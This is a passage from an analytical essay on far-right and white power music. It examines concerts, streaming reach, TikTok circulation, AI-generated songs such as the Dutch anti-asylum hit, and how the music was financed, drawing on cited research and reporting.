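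Most of all, the boy lacks contact with other members. *American Swastika* (Simi and Futrell, 2015) describes how activists used hidden gatherings to overcome isolation by connecting with one another. The boy has no one to drive him home, lend him a record or ask why he missed last month's show. He can also stop listening without letting anybody down, so the song by itself gives him little reason to stay. One important exception is that someone who becomes more extreme alone also has no friends in a group to hold him back, and Lopes found a generated song that urged lonely, suicidal listeners to attack crowded places.

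Nobody has tested whether people respond differently to the same white power song in a crowd and alone, and such an experiment would be hard to justify. The evidence that crowds matter therefore comes from interviews with people who enjoyed them. It supports the claim that gatherings kept members loyal better than it supports any estimate of how much.

Losing the band matters less than losing the gathering, because a hall full of people could chant along to a generated song played over loudspeakers, and most of what the crowd adds would remain. But bands gave people a reason to gather. It is hard to imagine 500 skinheads travelling to Georgia to hear a playlist, so if the songs are generated, somebody else has to assemble the crowd.

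### Who still gathers

In May 2026, the far-right activist Tommy Robinson held a Unite the Kingdom rally in London. According to Williamson, Childs and Webb (2026), in *Revealed*, Robinson told the crowd that a "war of propaganda" was under way, and then screens outside Parliament showed the video for a song by Danny Bones, an AI-generated rapper. The crowd heard the song together, as they would have heard a band. But they had come for the rally, so we can learn little from the event about whether a performer who does not exist could draw a crowd.

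Older kinds of gathering also continue. Germany's domestic intelligence service tracks far-right music events, and opposition members of parliament regularly ask the government for the figures. *Musikveranstaltungen der extremen Rechten im zweiten Halbjahr 2025* (Bundestag, 2026) records 120 concerts and song evenings in the second half of 2025, the latter usually by a solo singer or small acoustic act. A follow-up answer published in July (Bundestag, 2026) raised the total for the first half of the year from 94 to 104, and the second-half total may also rise as late reports come in.

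| Far-right events with live music in Germany, 2025 | January to June | Average attendance | July to December | Average attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerts | 24 | 100 | 20 | 156 |
| Song evenings | 80 | 45 | 100 | 50 |
| Other events, such as rallies and talks | 70 | 106 | 76 | 95 |

The averages cover only events for which the authorities had attendance figures. Organisers announced or prepared 42 of the 120 concerts and song evenings in the second half of the year in secret, much as the Cleveland promoters had done. Of the 78 that the government could list openly, half took place in one Thuringian village, Brattendorf. The total therefore reflects activity in one place more than how widespread the scene is.

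The figures are probably also too low. The members of parliament who asked for them cited press reports of 17 events with music involving Alternative for Germany between July and October 2025, and the government replied that it had no information about them.

A longer comparison is difficult because it is unclear whether the older figure includes song evenings. A German anti-fascist group told the Southern Poverty Law Center that Germany had about 180 white power concerts a year before the government banned Blood & Honour there in 2000. If that number excludes song evenings, concerts have fallen by about three quarters, to 44 in 2025. If it includes them, the total has risen by about a quarter, to 224. Either way, people still went out to hear far-right musicians in person after AI song generators became widely available.

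AI music remains controversial within the German far-right music scene. The government reports that far-right use of AI for songs, lyrics and cover art has grown since 2024, and that a few accounts reach considerable audiences on YouTube and Spotify. It knew of no organised campaigns to produce AI music. So far, generated songs seem to have spread alongside the concerts without replacing them.

In Britain, HOPE not hate's *Great Yarmouth to Host Britain’s Biggest White Power Concert in Years* (2025) reported in August that promoters had sold almost 500 tickets, at £72 each, for a weekend of British, German and American bands. That is about the size of the Hammerfest crowd. HOPE not hate, an anti-fascist group, was campaigning for the Home Office to keep the foreign bands out, so it had some reason to stress the threat, yet it described the Nazi skinhead movement as having been very weak in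 recent years. These advance sales suggest that the older scene can still draw people to a special event, even if it has little to offer on an ordinary weekend.

Active clubs, a newer way of meeting, are small local groups of white nationalists who train together in combat sports, with music as a sideline. After prosecutors charged several members of the Rise Above Movement in 2018, its American leader, Robert Rundo, wanted local, decentralised groups that researchers and police would find harder to identify. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) reports in *The Rise Above Movement Plants a Flag in the White Power Music Scene* that Rundo's group started a record label in January 2022, with a rapper, No-Face Nate, as its first artist.

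The label sold a pack of eight CDs and 20 stickers for $25.75, and active clubs handed the material out locally, as Panzerfaust's volunteers had done with their sampler. Rundo suggested putting up stickers the night before a sporting event and then talking to the people who came. The songs often ended with links to the clubs' websites and Telegram channels, where listeners could find a group that met in person.

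In April 2022 the label asked its followers to suggest new artists, and within three weeks it had added two more. This was before Suno or Udio opened to the public. A club that wants its own music today doesn't need to find a rapper, and it already has a room where the same people meet every week, which the 4chan threads lacked. AI songs are therefore likely to do more for groups like these than for people who make and listen to them alone.

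## Production cost: what earlier price falls did and what AI changes

Before a white power song can influence anyone, somebody has to write, perform, record, copy and distribute it, and get a listener's attention. Production cost covers writing, performing and recording, and the rest is the cost of getting the song heard. AI song generators have cut production cost to almost nothing, but copying and distributing became cheap years earlier, and some activists had already found ways to do without a singer.

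| Part of the cost | What a band needed in 1983 | What cut the cost before AI song generators | What the generators change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | A tune and words | Borrowed melodies and backing tracks | They supply both, or set the user's words to music |
| Performing | A singer and musicians | Text-to-speech voices, samples of speeches | They replace the performers |
| Recording | A studio | Home recording | They replace the studio |
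| Copying | A pressing plant | Cassettes, CDs, digital files | Nothing |
| Distributing | Shops, mail order, paper sellers | Web shops, file sharing, streaming | Nothing |
| Winning attention | Concerts, magazines, friends | Social media feeds, for some songs | Nothing directly |

### Cheap copies and borrowed tunes

Cassettes let fans copy records for their friends at home. CDs brought the price of a white power sampler down to 15 cents by 2004, and digital files made copies free, which helped spread the message but reduced the labels' income. The internet also widened distribution. Antony McAleer, who managed the racist band Odin's Law, built the first website for Resistance Records in the 1990s, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center (2017). White Noise Records put out only four releases in its first period, but by 2000 fans could buy music by about 350 bands online.

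The web doesn't explain all of that growth, because the international network had been expanding for a decade before it. Further price falls also didn't keep every scene growing. According to New Humanist's review of Kirsten Dyck's *Reichsrock* (2017), a history of white power music around the world, Britain led in the 1970s and 1980s and the United States in the 1990s. Both scenes then faded because of internal disputes and defections, and in Britain also because anti-fascists harassed them. Germany still produced hundreds of bands and recordings despite police crackdowns, and the most productive bands were in Russia and parts of Eastern Europe.

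British activists could copy and share files as cheaply as Russian ones, so cost does not explain why the British scene shrank while the Russian one grew. The review attributes the decline to people and politics. Cheap distribution may better explain how the music spread as far as Japan and Colombia.

Activists also found ways to make songwriting easier. The American racist folk singer Paddy Tarleton put new words to old Irish rebel songs, including one from the 1920s, and defended this as "the folk tradition". Poor sound was not much of an obstacle either. Norwegian black metal bands recorded badly on purpose and reached listeners through tape-trading. Committed fans may even hear a rough recording as a sign of sincerity, although it is likely to put off outsiders.

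### Moon Man, a rapper without a voice

The "Moon Man" songs did without a human singer about sixteen years before Suno opened to the public. McDonald's created the character for advertisements in 1986 as Mac Tonight, who had a crescent moon for a head, and users of a joke-video site revived him in 2007. According to Salon's *Meet Moon Man* (2016), amateurs typed lyrics into the demonstration page of AT&T's text-to-speech program and laid the robotic voice over existing music. The first rap clip, in September 2007, used the backing track of a Lil Scrappy song.

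This method needed no singer, band, studio or original tune, but makers still had to write the words and fit them to the beat. The early clips were mostly crude parody, but over time the racism became sincere for at least some of the people involved.

Output was high for a project with no label or budget. Salon counted hundreds of songs by 2016. *Straight Outta 4chan*, by Peeler, Pieri and colleagues, analysed the covers of 99 albums from 2015 to 2022, taken from a fan-compiled encyclopedia. That is about twelve albums a year, roughly twice the rate at which Rock-O-Rama issued British neo-fascist records between 1984 and 1993.

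But Moon Man became popular only in early 2015, when users of 4chan and a similar forum, 8chan, discovered him. The voice software had been available for more than seven years, and anyone with an internet connection could have used it to make these songs, but few people cared. The songs became popular because a community now wanted them.

That community did not become a scene of the older kind. Peeler and colleagues found no evidence that the makers toured or took part in any physical music scene. But the character was hard to suppress. YouTube kept deleting the clips and AT&T blocked his name on its page, but fans reposted the songs and found other ways to produce the voice.

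The evidence that the songs radicalised anyone is weak. Peeler and colleagues write that people who carried out hateful attacks had heard this music as they became more extreme, but in most of the cases they describe, the music followed the attack. The man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 had urged his readers to make and spread memes, and Moon Man albums celebrated him afterwards. The researchers studied album covers, not listeners. They also note that some people who shared the songs may just have found a rapping fast-food mascot funny.

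Most tracks in fashwave, a far-right style of electronic music with a 1980s look, were instrumentals with political titles, and many used recordings of speeches instead of lyrics. One sampled the British politician Enoch Powell's 1968 speech against immigration, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Fashwave's most-watched track on YouTube had about 47,000 views.

Moon Man and fashwave brought rap and electronic music into white power music. Patrick Harrington had seen potential in both styles in the 1990s. Activists no longer had to find a rapper who shared their politics, but listeners could easily hear how the songs had been made. Moon Man's flat voice suited a joke, and it could hardly have passed for an ordinary singer's on the radio.

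### From months to minutes

AI song generators are cheap and sound good. Reporters for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the AI rapper funded by a far-right party* (2026) used widely available tools and took only minutes to make tracks in the style of Danny Bones, the AI-generated rapper whose video Tommy Robinson showed at his London rally. Heron Lopes, who studied the 4chan song threads, told them that such music would typically have taken months before these tools existed.

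Lopes was talking about polished songs. Moon Man's makers never needed a studio, so compared with them, a user of Suno or Udio mainly gains a convincing voice and an original tune.

A finished song is now nearly free to make, but a consistent character with well-edited videos evidently still takes work and money. The Node Project, the anonymous group behind Danny Bones, also produces videos, and the far-right party Advance UK paid it for a campaign film. A senior figure in the party said that hiring the group would cost "a significant amount of money".

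Anyone who wants an angry song may also have to write the words. *Emotions and Appraisals in Human and AI-Generated Song Lyrics about Queer Lives* (Klinger and Weber, 2026) used a language model to label the emotions in each stanza of human songs and of songs from Suno and its Singaporean rival Mureka. Among songs without a queer topic, the share of stanzas expressing anger was 25 percentage points lower in the AI songs. The gap was 56 points in hip hop and 11 in metal. The prompts asked only for a song about a type of person, so the results don't show how the services would respond to a request for an angry song, and the model that labelled the emotions had not been trained on lyrics. Still, the services seem to write cheerful lyrics by default. White power songs depend on grievance, and a user who wants that can paste in his own lyrics, as some of the 4chan users did.

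Changing a song's genre or language now costs nothing, as the 4chan threads showed. *Danny Bones* (Mendez, 2026) describes the rapper's sound as borrowed from international and anti-fascist culture, so the music's style gives listeners little warning of its politics.

The largest documented collection of AI propaganda songs comes from Russia's war in Ukraine. Terrecon, a Ukrainian research organisation, catalogued 981 AI-generated songs that it judged to be pro-Russian war propaganda, according to Главком's *Російська пропаганда отримала новий інструмент* (2026). The songs range from sentimental ballads to hard rock and are available on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube and Deezer. Some use ethnic slurs against Ukrainians, but they are not white power music. Most of those that Terrecon could date appeared after 2024. Terrecon's co-founder, Daria Verbytska, compared the songs to Russia's cheap,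 mass-produced drones.

One of the most popular of the 981 songs, a rock song made with Suno, gained more than two million YouTube views in two years. 24 Канал's *Россия заваливает стриминги ИИ-песнями с антиукраинской пропагандой и прославлением войны* (2026) names the uploader as a man from a settlement near Tyumen, in western Siberia. Nobody has established how far the Russian state was involved in making the songs. If the uploader acted alone, he made from his village what would once have needed a band and a studio. But the size of his audience was very unusual, as all 981 songs together had plays in the millions.

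### One song among 170,000

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes the best figures on how many songs now compete for listeners. Its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that it was receiving almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in April 2026, or 44% of its uploads. That implies a total of about 170,000 new tracks a day. At three minutes each, a single day's uploads would take almost a year to play continuously.

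The same calculation works for the company's earlier figures. Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* reports one of them, for January 2026.

| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | All tracks a day | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 154,000 | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 170,000 | 95,000 |

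Uploads by everyone else hardly changed, so nearly all the growth came from AI tracks. The growth has continued, and Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, puts the number at nearly 90,000 a day by October.

Suppose that listeners gave each day's new songs a fixed number of plays, spread evenly. A single song's share would have fallen by about 40%, from one in 100,000 in January 2025 to one in 170,000 in April 2026. But an activist who uploaded a hundred generated songs in April 2026 would have had 59 times the share that one song had in January 2025. Under this assumption, flooding the service with songs would work very well.

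Plays are not spread evenly, though. Most AI tracks on Deezer never get a single play. AI music receives between 1% and 3% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams to be fraudulent in 2025, mainly because people use fake plays to collect royalties. If 85% is right, genuine listening to AI music accounts for about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Uploading more songs does not add listeners if nobody plays them. Unplayed songs may not even stay online. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, reported in July that the company planned to delete tracks that had gone unplayed for months.

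Deezer's policy of keeping the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations accounts for part of this result, so listeners on other services may hear more of them. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In an accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Deezer sells its detection software, so it benefits from publicising the problem, but the figure is still good evidence that AI songs can reach people who did not look for them. One track is a small share of anyone's listening, and Deezer does not say how many of the songs were political.

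### Do cheaper songs mean more radicalisation?

The argument that cheaper songs will cause more radicalisation has three premises: cheaper production increases the number of extremist songs, more songs lead to more listening, and more listening radicalises more people.

There is good evidence that cheaper production leads to more extremist music. Moon Man's anonymous fans produced more than a record label did, and most of the songs with known dates in Terrecon's catalogue appeared after AI music generators became available. Nobody has counted all the far-right AI songs, so the size of the increase is unknown. Deezer's upload figures can't be used to estimate it, because the company believes that most AI uploads are for fraud.

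The second is much weaker, because people who wanted white power music already had more of it than they could use. GNET (2024) still described songs by Skrewdriver, which had ended three decades earlier, as current propaganda. The Southern Poverty Law Center (2024) analysed leaked customer data from Midgard, a neo-Nazi music shop. One of the shop's ten most-bought items was a RAHOWA album, with 43 sales in the period the leak covered. Some fans surely had the album as a free file, so sales understate listening. But the shop clearly did not have many customers waiting for new records.

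Promoters have behaved as if attention were scarce. When Robert Rundo's label started in 2022, he wanted to market its music to young white people at hockey games, motocross courses and NASCAR races, according to the ADL. The makers of Danny Bones could have generated thousands of songs but put their effort into promoting a few. He had only four tracks when the Bureau reported on him in March 2026, with more than 250,000 Spotify streams in total. His makers cut the songs into short clips, which gained another 2.7 million views, and a supporter paid for an advertisement on TikTok.

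Mass production wins attention in some fields. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network that used synthetic newsreaders, invented headlines and machine-written scripts to cover the war in Ukraine, which millions of people already followed daily. News goes out of date, so viewers keep needing more of it, whereas a fan can play the same Skrewdriver album for forty years. Songs about a riot or an election are closer to news, so cheap production is likely to matter more for them than for anthems.

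The third premise leaves out the recruiter. Most of the former members in Simi and colleagues' study needed one, and cheaper songs do not provide one.

The argument is strongest where songs were scarce. In the 1980s, a lone activist with no musical friends could not make a record. Propagandists who want to address another country in its own language face a similar shortage. In 2023, Russian propagandists used AI to make Ukrainian-language songs meant to disrupt Ukraine's mobilisation. The sound studies blog Sounding Out! reports that the songs went viral. Ukrainian singers willing to record them were presumably very hard to find.

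## Reaching listeners outside the movement

The Russian songs in Ukrainian could work even if no listener joined anything. Far-right music can have a similar aim, called mainstreaming, which means getting people outside the movement to accept or repeat extremist ideas. Unlike recruitment, mainstreaming can succeed without producing new members, for example if people who would never go to a white power concert start to describe immigrants as invaders.

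In May 2024, a crowd of young Germans at a bar on Sylt, an expensive holiday island, sang a slogan demanding that foreigners get out, to the tune of "L'Amour toujours", an apolitical dance hit by the Italian DJ Gigi D'Agostino. Geboers and Bösch (2025), in *Malicious earworms and useful memes*, link the chant to TikTok, where far-right users had already attached their message to the song. News coverage of the party then gave TikTok users a new recording to copy. The singers did not need to belong to any group to repeat its slogan, and the slogan spread without AI.

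Mainstreaming is harder to measure than recruitment. A group can count its new members, but nobody records who has come to accept an idea. Play counts show at most that people heard a song, not whether it changed their minds.

### Milder words, wider audience

White power labels tried to reach outsiders by making their music harder to recognise as extremist, partly through milder lyrics about pride and a wider choice of genres.

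Band names also became less explicit. A name like Extreme Hatred or Hate Crime puts off anyone who isn't already sympathetic, while Youngland would attract no attention on a poster. Prussian Blue, the name of a duo of young sisters, sounds like a paint colour, but Holocaust deniers also recognise it as a chemical residue they argue about.

The same approach works on streaming services. GNET describes Spotify playlists that look ordinary at first but have coded titles or descriptions that sympathisers recognise.

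Each change that makes a song acceptable to outsiders also removes some of the movement's message. A stranger who hears a song about loving one's country on the radio does not also hear a festival speaker explain the rest.

### Ultima Thule

The method had its greatest commercial success in Sweden in the early 1990s. Ultima Thule, a band from Nyköping, formed in 1984 and played what it called Viking rock, a mixture of punk, rock and folk melodies. Its first singer, Bruno Hansen, led the local "action group" of the neo-Nazi Nordic Realm Party, and an anti-immigration campaign called Keep Sweden Swedish sponsored the band's first record. Between 1984 and 1987 the band played about 30 skinhead concerts.

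Bert Karlsson, a record company manager who had helped found a populist party, then signed the band. Much of its material was patriotic without being openly racist, including versions of the national anthem and of songs by Evert Taube, one of Sweden's best-loved songwriters. *För fäderneslandet* ("For the Fatherland") sold more than 100,000 copies, about one for every 90 Swedes, and another album sold more than 80,000. At one point the band had three records in the Swedish Top 20. Karlsson's company soon cancelled the contract amid press criticism, and the band set up its own label.

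Writers still disagree about whether Ultima Thule was a white power band. Corte and Edwards call it one. Benjamin Teitelbaum, an ethnomusicologist who has studied Nordic nationalists, thinks that label is too simple, though he calls the band's relationship with neo-Nazism "dubious". The band denies being racist, and in 2001 it stopped playing when people in the audience gave Hitler salutes. But in 1994 it had opened a record shop that sold music by bands called Svastika and Vit Aggression ("White Aggression"). An album of patriotic songs isn't white power music if it is judged by its lyrics, but fans could buy white power music at the band's shop.

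Few buyers seem to have become much more involved. The band's fan club had about 900 members at one point, less than 1% of the number who bought its best-selling album, and joining the fan club was a much smaller step than joining a neo-Nazi group.

The political effect is also hard to find. The Sweden Democrats, a party that grew out of Keep Sweden Swedish, won about 14,000 votes in the 1994 election, far fewer than the number of people who bought the band's best-selling album. Many of those buyers were probably too young to vote, and the records may have made nationalist ideas seem more normal in ways that mattered later. The party entered parliament in 2010, but by then too much else had changed for anyone to trace its success to the music.

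### A German joke and a Dutch protest song

"Verknallt in einen Talahon" ("In Love with a Talahon") entered the German Top 50 in August 2024. Josua Waghubinger, who uses the name Butterbro, wrote the lyrics and used Udio to generate the music and vocals in the style of 1960s German pop. "Talahon" is a mocking name for young men, typically of Middle Eastern origin, who like German hip hop and wear fake designer clothes. In the song, a young woman falls for one of them.

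The Dutch song was more openly political. A man calling himself JW "Broken Veteran" released "Wij zeggen nee, nee, nee tegen een AZC" (roughly, "No to an asylum centre") on 9 October 2025, less than three weeks before a general election. He says he is an Afghanistan veteran from Rotterdam. He had made almost 200 AI songs since April, at first about war and mental illness and from June also about asylum seekers and pro-Palestinian protesters. A hardcore (fast electronic dance) remix entered the Dutch Single Top 100 at number 28 on 1 November and rose to number 5.

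By 7 November people in the Netherlands were playing the song more than 200,000 times a day on Spotify, where only a Taylor Swift single did better in the country. It also reached the top of Spotify's global viral chart, which ranks songs by how fast interest in them is growing, so a song popular in one small country can lead it.

People disagree about whether either song is extremist. Waghubinger presented his as a light-hearted response to macho behaviour, while Geboers and Bösch think it helped make the Talahon caricature more negative. Both could be right, because the far right can use a stereotype that others spread as a joke. Geboers and Bösch found that accounts posting extremist content also used the figure of the Talahon.

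Several Dutch media outlets called the asylum song far-right and xenophobic. Its maker told the newspaper *Algemeen Dagblad* that he objected only to people who disrupt the country, not to foreigners. Spotify decided the song did not break its rules. A Dutch lawyer, Emile van Reydt, thought it stayed just within the law because its words were vague and did not target a clearly defined group. White power labels had used vagueness in the same way.

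The OECD's *AI-Generated Anti-Asylum Song Sparks Outcry in the Netherlands*, from its catalogue of AI incidents, lists Dutch press reports about the song, with automatically generated notes on whether each one describes a harm. Two of the reports appeared on the same day with almost the same headline. According to the note on one, the song was harming communities, but according to the note on the other, there was no evidence that it had harmed anyone. Neither note was based on a study of listeners, because nobody had carried one out.

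On 11 November the song disappeared from streaming services, and accounts of the reason differ. Spotify, which had already declined to remove it, said the rights holder had withdrawn it, meaning DistroKid, the song's distributor. The maker said he had not agreed to this. In a YouTube video he suggested that someone had hacked his accounts, and said he was trying to get the song back up. His suspicion had some basis, because a few days earlier someone had briefly changed the artist's name on the song and added a taunting message to the credits. But the Dutch trade magazine *Entertainment Business* then reported that the distributor had stopped working with him. The most likely explanation is that DistroKid removed the song without his consent, which would fit Spotify's statement and the maker's complaint, but not his suspicion of hacking.

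AI contributed to these two hits mainly by letting one person make them quickly. Ultima Thule took about eight years, and the help of a well-connected record company manager, to get from its first concerts to the charts, while JW needed about seven months. But almost all of his 200 songs failed. The one that succeeded came out during an election campaign and a wave of protests against asylum centres, so the public argument probably explains much of its success.

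Apolitical AI songs were also doing well at the time. DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) reports that a wholly AI-generated country song reached number one on a Billboard chart of digital sales in November 2025. It also cites a survey in which 97% of respondents could not tell AI tracks from human ones.

### A sound that stays searchable

Most far-right songs never enter a chart. Geboers and Bösch studied how such songs circulated on TikTok around the state elections in Saxony and Thuringia on 1 September 2024 (they mistakenly name Saxony-Anhalt instead of Saxony). A fatal knife attack in Solingen nine days earlier had increased support for far-right ideas.

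To test what TikTok recommends, the researchers first set up new accounts, made them follow right-wing parties and conservative news outlets, and compared the resulting feeds in Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. The German feed contained slightly more extremist and borderline posts than the other two. The test used too few accounts to show what a typical user sees.

For the main part of the study, the researchers searched two nationalist hashtags in late August and found two racist songs that recurred in the results. They collected posts that used these songs, then checked in early October and early December whether the posts were still online. One song insults people of Turkish descent and calls for killing them, but the posts used only its wordless opening, which fans recognise. The other dates from 1997 and sets lyrics about killing immigrants to the tune of a 1970s German hit. Most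 posts using it included the words.

| Posts collected in August 2024 | Still online in early October | Still online in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Wordless opening, with ambiguous images | 85% | 75% |
| Wordless opening, with hateful text | 66% | 53% |
| 1997 song, all posts | 89% | 86% |
| 1997 song, posts with hateful text | 65% | 59% |

Posts with hateful text disappeared more often than posts that were hateful only in their sound. Posts using the 1997 song survived more often than those using a wordless clip of the other song, even though the 1997 song openly calls for violence. Huether (2026) also argues in *Sonic Contagion and the Typologies of Hate on TikTok* that moderation systems are built mainly to detect text and images and often neglect sound.

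The figures don't show how many of the missing posts TikTok removed, because the researchers couldn't tell those from posts their authors had deleted. They also did not check how many ordinary TikTok posts disappear over three months, so losing a quarter of them may not be unusual. Two of the groups were small, with 65 posts with ambiguous images and 38 with hateful text, although the gap between their results is larger than chance would usually produce.

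The posts were not popular. Those with the wordless opening averaged 1,821 plays and those with the 1997 song averaged 1,457. Posts under a hashtag used by fascists averaged 73,352, but many of those were set to mainstream hits. Geboers and Bösch infer that TikTok had barred the two songs from its personalised feed, which it can do without deleting the posts. That is plausible, but the counts could also be low because the accounts had few followers.

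People can still find a song by searching for it after TikTok stops recommending it. When someone uploads a video with its own audio, TikTok gives that audio its own page. Other users can press a button to put the audio on their videos, which then appear on the page too. Barring the posts from recommendations doesn't remove the page. If TikTok deletes the audio, someone else can upload another copy, which gets a new page.

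People can also find these songs by accident. When the researchers searched for the harmless 1970s hit from a new account, the first two results used the racist version. A search for "L'Amour toujours" turned up a version mixed with a speech praising Hitler, which users had copied 1,036 times. The study cites a finding that 67% of German TikTok users regularly use the search function, so many could come across these songs even if their feeds contain none.

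The researchers also describe a related study of a far-right song that users had added to pictures of motorbikes. Of the 36 accounts sampled, three were clearly fascist. The other 33 were not clearly right-wing, and their owners probably liked motorbikes and copied a sound that other riders were using. They spread the song without necessarily adopting its ideas, so counting a song's uses overstates how mainstream its ideas have become.

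AI song generators fit easily into this system, but it does not depend on them. Most of the fascist accounts that Geboers and Bösch mapped gathered around existing hits, which already had an audience. Famous performers can give hateful songs a much wider reach. In May 2025, Ye, formerly Kanye West, released a song praising Hitler. Huether describes how Spotify and SoundCloud removed it within hours, while its 25-second chorus kept circulating on TikTok. Huether chose such cases to illustrate a theory, so they don't show how common hateful sounds are.

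### What a stream count shows

Most claims about the reach of AI songs rely on stream counts. On Spotify, a stream means an account played at least 30 seconds of a song. The count does not show how many people listened, why they listened, or whether a given play came from a person.

The Dutch song had more than 1.5 million streams before it disappeared. If the average listener played it five times, about 300,000 people heard it, or one in 60 of the Dutch population. Some of them were surely journalists, opponents and curious people. Ultima Thule probably got more listening from one album, since 100,000 buyers who each played ten songs twice would account for two million plays. Buying a record also takes more interest than streaming a song for half a minute.

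Sometimes listeners hear a song they didn't choose. Headphonesty's *Spotify’s Algorithm Keeps Recommending AI Songs With Hateful Lyrics, Users Report* describes a man who was listening to a playlist of 1950s Christmas music when Spotify automatically played a racist parody of a famous Christmas song. The parody appeared to be AI-generated and closely imitated the old recordings. Spotify bases its recommendations on the habits of similar listeners, online descriptions and the sound of a track, but according to the article the process doesn't check the lyrics. The company removed the song after the complaint spread, but the account behind it still had about 26,000 monthly listeners, some of whom may also have heard it by accident. The story rests on one user's report, but the song was much more openly racist than either of the chart hits.

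Spotify has since said that it removed more than 50 million AI-generated and spam tracks from its recommendations in a year (McNeal, 2026, *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*). This should reduce accidental plays, although a song aimed at a real audience may not look like spam.

People also stream songs to make a point. Ad Valvas' *Students beat AI song with Sophie Straat* reports that when the Dutch asylum song was close to number one on Spotify's national chart, an Amsterdam student sent round a message asking people to play a different song instead. The rival song reached first place on 9 November. Supporters of the asylum song could have done the same, and a song's chart position partly reflects how well its fans organise.

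Plays can also be faked. Michael Smith of North Carolina used bots to play AI-generated songs and collected the royalties. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and received 18 months in prison in October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Compton (2026) reports in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* that he ran up to 10,000 fake accounts at a time. According to Fortune (2024), the 2024 indictment put his output at about 661,000 streams a day, more than three times the Dutch song's daily streams near its peak. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) gives a much higher figure of 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, or about 2.7 million a day.

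But Smith wanted money, and he kept his songs out of the charts by spreading the plays over tens of thousands of AI songs so that no single one would attract attention. With 20,000 songs, 661,000 streams a day would come to about 33 each. Pushing one political song up a chart would mean concentrating the plays on it, and a streaming service can spot a sudden jump more easily. The case shows that someone can buy plays in large numbers, but not that he could use them to get a song into the charts without being caught.

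There is no evidence that anyone faked the Dutch song's streams, and its appearance in the Single Top 100 and the public row about it suggest that many real people heard it. Smaller totals, such as the 250,000 Spotify streams for Danny Bones, deserve more suspicion because a few hundred bots could produce that many within weeks. To treat a stream count as a measure of mainstreaming, researchers would need to know how many people listened, how many came back, and whether any changed their minds. The streaming services have data on the first two, but only a survey of listeners could answer the third.

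## How extremist music made money, and whether AI songs can

Streaming services pay by the play, so a stream count is a fairly good guide to what a song earns, though a poor one to what listeners think. How the earnings affect a movement depends on who gets them. A singer or label owner may keep them as personal income. The movement gains only if money is left over after costs and somebody spends it on staff, buildings, leaflets or elections.

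Writers on white power music often don't distinguish sales from profits. Ritzmann, Schindler and colleagues (2021), in *Financing patterns and networks of violence-oriented right-wing extremist actors in Germany*, complain that journalists call the trade a business worth millions without saying which they mean. They think that only a small circle of German organisers can earn even part of their living from the movement, and that most activists have ordinary jobs.

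### Thirteen dollars a disc

Around 2000, a white power CD cost about $2 to make and sold for about $15. An observer of the trade told the Los Angeles Times that the exact price was $14.88, which combines two neo-Nazi number codes. The difference left a label about $13 on each disc it sold directly to a fan, and less on discs it sold in bulk to other distributors.

Recording, postage, staff and advertising had to come out of the $13. Resistance Records spent $6,000 on each issue of its magazine in 1996, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Racist Label Resistance Records Isn’t Slowing Down*. It therefore had to sell about 460 CDs at full price to pay for one issue.

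Interpol estimated in 1999 that the European trade was worth $3.4 million a year, and said its profit margins were better than those on hashish. Profit margins measure the return on each sale, not how many people were buying. Corte and Edwards and the Southern Poverty Law Center repeat the $3.4 million figure, but neither explains how Interpol arrived at it.

German figures suggest that Interpol's estimate may have been too low. Ritzmann and colleagues report that German labels have released about 100 recordings in a typical year since the late 1990s, and cite an estimate of 3,000 to 5,000 copies of each around 2000. The low end of that range is 300,000 discs a year, which would have brought in $4.5 million at $15 each, more than Interpol's figure for the whole of Europe. Many copies may have gone unsold or sold at a discount, though, and nobody kept reliable records of a trade that was illegal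 in much of the continent. Corte and Edwards also suspect an underestimate, partly because they think bans raised profits by pushing sales into an untaxed black market. The Interpol figure is only a rough guide to the size of the trade, a few million dollars a year.

How much of this was profit is even less certain. Corte and Edwards cite no financial accounts for their claim that the music paid for racist parties and organisations, but their interviews show that activists valued the money. Patrick Harrington, the former National Front figure, called the music "a big earner for the movement" and thought the party could have earned more if it had run the business more professionally. Stieg Larsson said that far-right groups had previously relied partly on counterfeiting and bank robbery, which were much riskier than selling records.

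### Resistance Records

Resistance Records is the best-documented case of music paying for a political organisation. By its leaders' account, it made its first healthy profit in 1996, on sales of about $300,000. It was filling about 120 orders a month, or around $200 an order, so many of its customers were probably distributors and shops. Burdi said he could often sell an album's whole first pressing to European distributors before it was made.

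In April 1997 the Michigan authorities raided the label over unpaid sales tax, and Burdi's prison term began the same year. SPLC's reports of the raid show how unreliable the figures in this field are. According to the earlier report, police took 10,000 CDs. According to a later one, they took as many as 200,000 tapes and CDs, worth up to $3 million. Burdi told SPLC that the label had sold between 60,000 and 100,000 in the previous three years, so the larger figure would be at least twice its sales over that period.

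By October 1999, William Pierce of the National Alliance had paid nearly $250,000 to acquire Resistance Records. More than $100,000 of this went to the two sellers, according to SPLC's *National Alliance Leader William Pierce Hopes to Acquire Hate Label, Resistance Records*. The same article reports that the label sold 50,000 CDs a year at its height, and cites one founder's claim that it grossed $10,000 a month. These figures imply income of $2.40 per CD, barely more than each cost to make, so at least one of them is probably wrong.

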